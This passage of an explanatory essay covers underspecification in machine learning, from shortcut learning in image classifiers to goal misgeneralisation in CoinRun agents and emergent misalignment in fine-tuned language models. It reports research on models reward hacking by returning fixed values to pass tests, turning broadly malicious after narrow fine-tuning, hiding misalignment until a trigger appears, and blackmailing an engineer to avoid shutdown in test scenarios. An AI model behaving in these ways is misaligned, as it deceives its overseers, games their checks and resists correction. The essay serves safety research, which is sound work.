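Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that model size can inflate these similarity scores. Wider models can score higher by chance, and deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare, of which researchers often report the highest-scoring. After a correction based on randomly shuffled data, similarity in local neighbourhoods still rose with model size, but the rise largely disappeared for measures of the whole arrangement. They call the weaker hypothesis that models agree on local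 neighbourhoods the Aristotelian hypothesis. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that correcting the maximum over layers can itself make the rise disappear, so convergence of the whole arrangement remains an open question.

Even complete convergence would not guarantee that models use the intended rule. Waterbirds tend to be near water, and a model that captures the statistics of the world will capture that too. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the general worry that agreement between models may partly reflect shared spurious correlations. A representation also does not determine which of its features a classifier will use. The networks that Kirichenko and colleagues trained on Waterbirds had learned features of the birds but relied heavily on the background. Convergence would reduce underspecification by making models more alike, but they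 could still all take the same shortcut.

### The intended rule as the causal rule

So far, "intended" has meant whatever the model's makers want. The argument would be weaker if the word had an objective meaning that training could track.

One candidate is the causal rule, which uses the features that determine the label and ignores those that merely accompany it. Marty and colleagues use the term this way in an example where a digit's shape determines its label, while the link between colour and label varies between data sources. Causal relations don't depend on anyone's wishes, and a learner with data from enough different environments could in principle discover them.

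But causes don't determine which task a developer has in mind. Wetlands attract waterbirds whether the developer wants to recognise the bird or the habitat. And in medicine, the disease usually causes the shadow on the X-ray, so nothing in the picture causes the diagnosis, and one would have to look instead for features that the disease produces.

Adversarial examples are a hard case for that version. An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make a network misclassify it. Geirhos and colleagues cite *Adversarial examples are not bugs, they are features* (Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) for the finding that these alterations change patterns that people can't see but that predict the class very well.

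A pattern can be invisible and still predictive. Suppose that each of 10,000 pixels is on average 0.02 units brighter than a baseline in pictures of cats and 0.02 units darker in pictures of dogs, while independent random variation in each pixel has a standard deviation of 1. A single pixel identifies the animal 50.8% of the time. The sum of all the pixels' differences from the baseline has a mean of 200 for cats and −200 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign identifies the animal 97.7% of the time. Darkening every pixel in the cat pictures by 0.04 and brightening every pixel in the dog pictures by the same amount reduces this accuracy to 2.3%, although each pixel changes by only a twenty-fifth of its standard deviation.

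If such a pattern came from the camera, it would be an ordinary shortcut. But it could also come from the animals, for instance from the fine structure of their fur. The species would then cause the pattern, just as it causes the shape of the ears, and the pattern could hold in photographs taken anywhere. In that case, the causal sense gives no reason to prefer the ears. Developers who worry about tampering would still reject a rule based on the pattern, but others might welcome the extra accuracy.

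### The intended rule as the rule people use

The second candidate is the rule that people use. It excludes the invisible patterns in the cat example, because people go by the ears. It also explains why researchers count reliance on texture as a shortcut, although an animal's coat is as much a part of the animal as its outline. Researchers can measure how closely a network matches this rule by showing people and networks the same pictures with conflicting cues and comparing their answers.

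Human judgement fails as a standard for the intended solution when the makers want something better. Geirhos and colleagues note that this may be the aim in medicine and safety-critical uses. They also describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example by a metal token visible on the scan, and to combine this with the hospital's pneumonia rate.

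Suppose a network outperforms radiologists on an i.i.d. test by using a pattern they have never noticed. The pattern might be an early sign of disease or a trace of the scanner. Comparing the network with the radiologists can't settle which it is, because they use neither. Testing the network on scans from other hospitals or explaining how the pattern arises might settle it. The early sign is acceptable because it works in the conditions where doctors will use the network, and someone has to specify those conditions.

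People do not have a rule for every input either. Geirhos and colleagues require a good o.o.d. test to have a well-defined intended solution, which images of white noise lack. The intention therefore picks out a group of rules that agree wherever the makers care about the answer, rather than a single function. The less the makers demand, the easier it is for training to satisfy them. In the stars and moons example, suppose the makers care only about shapes that move and never about shapes that change size. Two of the six unseen combinations then need a particular label and the other four can have any, so $2^4 = 16$ of the 64 labellings count as intended, including the size rule.

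### What remains of the argument

Networks are strongly and fairly consistently biased towards learning some rules over others, and in some tasks these biases favour the intended rule. The claim that a network is no more likely to learn the intended rule than any other is therefore false as a general statement.

This agreement isn't always luck, because people select the components for a purpose. That makes the fourth premise the weakest of the four. Teney and colleagues suggest that ReLU suits image classification because researchers arrived at it by trial and error, largely on vision tasks. However, researchers have mostly selected designs by their i.i.d. scores, which a shortcut can raise as well as the intended rule can. Selecting designs by o.o.d. tests could favour the intended rule more directly, at least under the conditions those tests cover.

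When two rules agree on the training distribution, the developers' intention does not by itself make training more likely to find the one they intended. Any advantage the intended rule has must come from a property that can be described without mentioning the intention, such as needing fewer weights or resembling something the network learned earlier. How often intended rules have such an advantage is an empirical question, and the answer differs between classifying photographs and modular addition. A developer who expects training to find the intended rule should be able to name the property that favours it and check that this property does not favour a shortcut more.

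## Goals and policies: the same problem in agents and language models

An agent acts many times, and each action changes what it observes next, whereas a classifier gives one answer per input. The agent learns a policy, which is a function from observations to actions. In reinforcement learning, the designers write a reward function that scores what happens instead of supplying the correct actions, and the optimiser adjusts the policy to collect more reward. A solution is a policy that gets a high reward in the training environments and in new ones from the same distribution. A language model also has a policy, since it takes in the text so far and chooses the next token.

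### A wrong reward and an ambiguous one

Suppose developers ask a model for a function that adds up a list of numbers, and reward the model if the function returns 3 for the list [1, 2]. A model that writes a function returning 3 for every list gets the full reward. This is reward hacking, in which developers end up rewarding behaviour they do not want.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) study a different failure, which they call goal misgeneralisation. The reward is correct, but another goal would have earned just as much of it during training. In a new environment, the agent remains competent but pursues that other goal.

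One can distinguish reward hacking from goal misgeneralisation by scoring the unwanted behaviour with the original reward. The function that always returns 3 still gets full marks, while an agent with a misgeneralised goal scores badly. To fix reward hacking, developers have to change what they reward, for instance by testing the function on lists the model can't see. To fix goal misgeneralisation, they can leave the reward alone and add training environments in which the intended and learned goals require different behaviour. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, because designers can also choose a reward that works well in training and fails elsewhere.

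Goal misgeneralisation is underspecification in D'Amour and colleagues' sense, and Langosco and colleagues describe it that way. Reward hacking can be closer to a structural failure, as when a programming problem is too hard for the model to solve and the hack gets more reward than any honest attempt it can make.

### CoinRun

CoinRun is a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth a reward of 10, and nothing else earns a reward. A program generates the levels, so memorising one sequence of moves does not help. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned exactly the same reward.

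When the coin was moved to a random place, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still dodging the obstacles. This happened with several random seeds, so it is another case of an underspecified pipeline that repeatedly produces the same shortcut.

An agent that runs right will often hit the coin by accident, so the success rate alone is misleading. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels. It got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent used to measure how many coins an agent picks up in passing. The difference of 3.63 points may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

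Langosco and colleagues then placed the coin at random in a small share of the training levels. When 2% of the levels were randomised this way, the agents went for the coin far more reliably, and more random levels helped further. Fewer than 2% of the levels are evidence against "go right", because an agent that runs right still picks up some of the randomly placed coins. If it picks up about 55% of them, it misses the coin in only about 0.9% of all training levels ($0.02 \times 0.45$).

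The Waterbirds classifiers relied on the background even though 5% of the training images were exceptions, probably because they could memorise those few images. An agent trained on a great many generated levels gains little from memorising any of them.

The exceptions do not have to cover every position either. In another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins spread evenly over the rightmost 20% of the level also found coins anywhere else. Agents in mazes needed more variation. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner, and it still went to the corner when the cheese was elsewhere. They then varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner, and the agent kept using location as a guide until that region was quite large.

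### Which goal, exactly?

Both "go right" and "go to the wall" describe what the CoinRun agent learned, because the coin always lay beside the wall. To tell the two apart, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent carried on through the wall all 114 times it reached it.

The training method used an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow from a given situation. The critic's estimate was highest when the agent stood at the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no noticeable difference. One training run on one reward therefore led the actor and the critic to learn different substitutes for the intended goal, the coin.

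Colour and shape compete in agents as they do in classifiers. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. Excluding trials where the red line was in the way, the agent went to the gem 89% of the time ($n = 102$).

The last example from Langosco and colleagues, which has no counterpart in the image experiments, is an agent that collects keys to open chests. Each key opens one chest, and only opening chests earns reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. When tested with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Collecting a key is a step towards the reward, and the agent encounters keys more often than it receives rewards. Langosco and colleagues expect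 agents to pick up such substitutes because they are easier to learn.

All of this talk of goals needs some discipline, since one can describe any behaviour as the pursuit of something. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a path $\tau$ through a grid. One is an agent heading for some square, the other a device that reacts to each position without any goal. If both are equally likely beforehand, then

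$$p(\text{agent}\mid\tau) = \frac{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)}{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)+p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)}$$

where $p_{\text{agt}}$ averages over all possible target squares and $p_{\text{dev}}$ over all possible devices. For a path that leads neatly to the place where the goal used to be, the negative logarithms of the two probabilities are 14.1 and 30, so the agent explanation is about eight million times more probable. For a policy that had memorised one route and moved at random once it started elsewhere, the chance of being an agent came out at 7%. The calculation is feasible only in tiny worlds, and it requires a list of possible goals. But it makes precise how this failure differs from ordinary incompetence. A classifier that fails gives a wrong label, whereas a capable agent with the wrong goal can go on to do a good deal of harm.

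### A small dataset and a large prior

The CoinRun agents started from random weights, but developers usually pre-train a language model on a huge collection of text, then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want. A few thousand examples can't determine how a model should answer every possible question, so what the model has already learned decides much of how it generalises from them.

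In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, a chat model from OpenAI, on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, such as praising dictators or recommending crimes, an effect called emergent misalignment. According to Nadaf's *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the rate of malicious answers was 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48 questions fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same kind of code as material for a security course.

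At least two solutions fit such data. The narrow one is "write insecure code", and the general one is "behave badly". A variant of the two-feature example from the section on the optimiser shows why training might end in the general one. Suppose that all the training examples are bad answers on a single topic. A weight $u$ makes answers worse on every topic, with a strength $B$ that depends on pre-training, and a weight $v$ makes them worse on this topic alone, with strength 1. To fit the examples, the changes to the weights have to satisfy

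$$Bu + v = 1$$

The smallest change that does so shifts answers on all other topics by $B^2/(B^2+1)$ as much as on the trained one. That is 90% for $B = 3$. If the bad examples cover $k$ topics, each with a narrow weight of its own, the share becomes

$$\frac{kB^2}{kB^2+1}$$

With $B = 1$, it rises from 50% for one topic to 80% for four, because one general change replaces four narrow ones. No real model is this simple, but Nadaf found an effect in the same direction. Spreading a fixed amount of bad data over four topics produced more broad misalignment than the combined effects of added variety and mechanically merging separate fine-tunes could explain.

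*Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (2026) compares the two solutions in real models. Ordinary fine-tuning led to the general solution. The model could also represent the narrow one, but the researchers obtained it only by adding a penalty, based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, for changing the model's answers on other topics. The general solution was more efficient, meaning that it reached a lower loss for a change of the same size, and more stable, meaning that random disturbances of the weights damaged it less. These are soft preferences, like image classifiers' preference for colour over orientation. The penalty works much like conflicting examples, because it brings in cases where the two solutions differ.

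### Where the general solution comes from

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. They also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, where the model receives only a score for each answer. A score contains far less information than a written example, so it can hardly have taught the model a new character. They conclude that general misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it.

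Wang and colleagues looked for that representation with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal values down into many directions, few of which are active at once. Ten of the 2.1 million directions had a particularly strong influence on misalignment. The strongest was most active on text that quotes morally dubious characters. Adding this direction to the ordinary model's internal values made it misaligned, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed the misalignment. They suggest that pre-training on human writing teaches a model many personas. Strengthening a bad persona lowers the loss by making the bad examples more probable, but it also strengthens the persona's other habits.

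In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues searched a million web documents for the sources of similar directions in four open-weight models, and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. This suggests that such stories may have created the directions, but a document can match a direction without having created it. Pre-training a model without these stories would be the decisive experiment.

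Nadaf intervened more directly, on a 14-billion-parameter model. Before any fine-tuning, Nadaf had the model read identical answers under two descriptions of the speaker, one reckless and one careful, and recorded how its internal values differed. The differences for four unrelated topics overlapped far more than expected by chance. Removing the shared directions throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing random directions had no effect. However, removing the shared directions also eliminated the narrow behaviour. The result therefore shows that both solutions depended on these directions, but not that the model learns the narrow solution when the general one is unavailable. And since the model had already been instruction-trained, the directions may not come from pre-training alone.

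Two results are reasons for caution about the whole phenomenon. In Nadaf's own fine-tunes, insecure code led to misaligned answers in 1.8% to 5.2% of cases and the educational version in 4.5% to 8.0%, the reverse of the original finding. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes models that seemed to recover after a handful of good examples. The recovery depended largely on answer length, and once the researchers equalised the lengths, they could push the models back and forth between good and bad behaviour.

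Wang and colleagues also reported a fast recovery with 120 examples of secure code. Correct health advice worked nearly as well on the broad misalignment, reducing it to 0.5%. But the model that recovered through health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one that recovered through secure code, so the health advice apparently reversed the broad misalignment while leaving more of the narrow coding behaviour in place.

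The proportion of bad answers needed to cause some misalignment also varied, from 25% of the training mixture for health advice to 75% for code. Training a model to cheat on real programming tasks did not make it broadly misaligned in these tests, but did make it more deceptive. A flawed reward that teaches a model to cheat can therefore also lead it to behave badly in other situations.

### The same answers under a different prompt

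The security-course result suggests that a model can generalise differently from the same answers if the prompt gives another reason for them. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) turned this into a method in *Inoculation Prompting*. In their simplest experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths questions with answers in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then used Spanish and capitals for other questions too. In a second run, they used the same questions and answers but put the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before each question. When tested without the instruction, this model answered in English but still often used capitals. An instruction about capitals had the opposite effect.

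The same approach also reduced emergent misalignment. When every training example began with "You are a malicious, evil assistant", models still learned to write insecure code but showed far less misalignment elsewhere. The wording had to describe the unwanted trait. A very similar prompt that did not mention the errors in the code had no such effect.

Tan and colleagues argue that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, which reduces the pressure to change the model in general. With cross-entropy loss, if the model gives the correct next token a probability of $p$, the gradient on that token's score has size $1 - p$. Suppose a Spanish word has a probability of 0.01 after an English question and 0.95 after an instruction to speak Spanish. The instruction then reduces the gradient towards Spanish from 0.99 to 0.05. Capital letters are as surprising as before, so they still get their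 full gradient. In effect, the developers deliberately use gradient starvation to limit learning of the unwanted trait.

"Speak Spanish" and "speak Spanish when told to" both fit the altered data, and a model that already follows instructions barely has to change to learn the second.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper with the same main title, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to reward hacking. They fine-tuned a small model entirely on programs that pass the visible test by returning a fixed value. They tried four instructions that asked for such programs, and with two of them the model later wrote correct solutions more often than before fine-tuning. It presumably learned the format and syntax from the examples without learning to cheat.

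The method is sensitive to wording. In a test on agreeing with users' wrong answers, replacing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" with "Respond as if" greatly reduced the benefit. The instructions that most strongly drew out the unwanted behaviour before training generally worked best, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four settings. Developers can use this to choose a prompt, but *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that such prompts often fail to draw out emergent misalignment, possibly because the model refuses harmful requests.

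Inoculation also does not remove the trait. Tan and colleagues found that a prompt such as "You write insecure code" could still bring out broad misalignment in an inoculated model, even though the prompt concerns only programming, and they could not fully explain why. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues more generally that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment until a trigger appears in the context. A test without the trigger would then miss the misalignment, much as an i.i.d. test misses a shortcut.

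### Training on the test and training on reasons

Developers have the same problem when they try to teach models good behaviour. In 2025, Anthropic found that models from several developers would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to train its Claude models not to do this.

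Researchers had a model generate tens of thousands of scenarios much like the test, then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model resisted the temptation to misbehave. Misbehaviour on three test scenarios fell only from 22% to 15%. The researchers then had the model write its answers under an instruction to weigh its ethical obligations, and removed the instruction before training. The actions in the data were just as correct as before, but the answers now gave reasons. Training on these answers reduced the rate to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much data reduced it to about 1%.

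Another dataset resembled the test much less. In it, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice, so the model never faces the dilemma itself. Three million tokens of this data improved the test score as much as about 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios. On a separate automated audit, which covers many other kinds of misconduct, training on test-like scenarios did not reduce misalignment, and the model trained on advice had the best overall result. Training on test-like scenarios also made the original test less useful, because a good score was no longer strong evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

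The datasets differed in more than whether they gave reasons or examples, so the comparison doesn't show that reasons generalise and examples do not. A model had carefully rewritten every answer in the advice set to fit the constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave. Without the rewriting, misbehaviour was 19%, hardly better than with no training. Most of the improvement therefore came from the content of the answers rather than the advice format.

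Kutasov and colleagues think the original failure came from gaps in the training. Nearly all the safety examples had been ordinary chats, whereas in the scenarios a model acted on its own with software tools. In situations the examples didn't cover, the model fell back on what it had learned in pre-training about AIs in dramatic stories. Consistent with this, it misbehaved considerably more when the AI in a scenario had a name other than Claude. Part of what it had learned apparently depended on the name, a spurious feature. Training on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

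The experiments used older models and the company's own tests, and Kutasov and colleagues do not expect these methods to stop a model from learning to hack a badly designed reward. Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update*, for another team at Anthropic, that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues' first attempt also generalised poorly, and their better results show only that training on some datasets generalises better.

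A few thousand bad examples can change a model's behaviour everywhere, while good examples often change little. This may be partly because the bad examples are less likely outputs for the model. Sonnet 4 resisted temptation in 78% of cases before the training, so filtered samples of its own answers differed little from what it already produced, and the gradient was small. Insecure code is a much less likely output for a model trained to be helpful. A remark in Kutasov and colleagues' appendix is consistent with this explanation. Training on well-behaved answers reduced misbehaviour more when a prompt calling for ruthlessness was placed before them, which is the reverse of inoculation.

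This is still guesswork, and researchers have only begun to measure the forces involved. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a framework for working out which training pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning.

### When the request is what's underspecified

People also describe prompts as "underspecified". *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) gives the example of a request for a function that returns the maximum of a list containing whole numbers, decimals and text. The request could mean the largest whole number, the largest number of any kind or the last string in alphabetical order. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the largest number of any kind every time, but the hidden tests required the largest whole number.

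An underspecified prompt is much easier to fix than an underspecified pipeline. If it is unclear what a trained model should do with one request, the user can add a sentence, or the model can ask what the user means. An underspecified pipeline leaves open which model training will return, and no user can settle that by rewording a request, because it concerns every input the model will ever receive.

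The two are connected, because training determines which reading a model falls back on. They also mislead people in the same way. Several tools ask a model for the same program many times and treat disagreement between the results as a sign that the request was ambiguous. Richter and Papadakis found that models often produce one wrong version consistently. If $k$ samples all behave alike, one can say with confidence $1-\delta$ that a different version has a probability of at most $\varepsilon$, where

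$$k = \left\lceil \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\varepsilon)} \right\rceil$$

If 29 samples all give the same version, we can be 95% confident that other versions make up at most a tenth of the model's answers. This describes what the model tends to do, not what the user wanted. Similarly, training runs with fifty different seeds can all learn the same shortcut even when the data also fit other solutions.

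Consistent wrong answers occurred on 3% of the tasks in one standard programming benchmark, about 10% in a second and 32% in a third. Some of these may be mistakes on hard problems rather than misread requests. Deliberately vague versions of the tasks provide clearer evidence. They raised the rate on the second benchmark to over 50%, so vagueness often produced more agreement on a wrong reading rather than more varied answers.

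### An ordinary shortcut in a language model

For agents trained from scratch, the comparison with image classifiers holds almost completely. "Go right" is a position rule like the one for stars and moons, and a few conflicting examples can remove it. Pre-training complicates the comparison by changing which rules are easy to learn, as it also did for image classifiers. In a language model, the things it makes easy to learn include whole characters and the habit of following instructions, so the typical failure can look different. A network that recognises waterbirds by the water fails when the background changes, whereas a model with emergent misalignment applies what it learned far outside the topic of its training.

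In one experiment, Wichers and colleagues fine-tuned the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 to rate restaurant reviews from 0 to 4, using data that contained a classic shortcut. In the training data, reviews that mentioned the ambiance always had a rating of 3 or 4, and all others had 0 to 2. The test data reversed this relation. Ordinary fine-tuning produced a model that relied on mentions of ambiance, as one would expect from any classifier. The researchers then added an instruction to the training prompts telling the model to rate reviews higher if they mentioned ambiance. The best version of this instruction recovered most of the lost accuracy, with the reviews and ratings unchanged.

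A ResNet cannot be instructed in this way, because it has no input through which anyone could tell it about backgrounds. In both cases, however, developers have to know which concept is relevant. Specific instructions worked better than vague ones, and instructions that named the wrong concept, such as food, did much worse.
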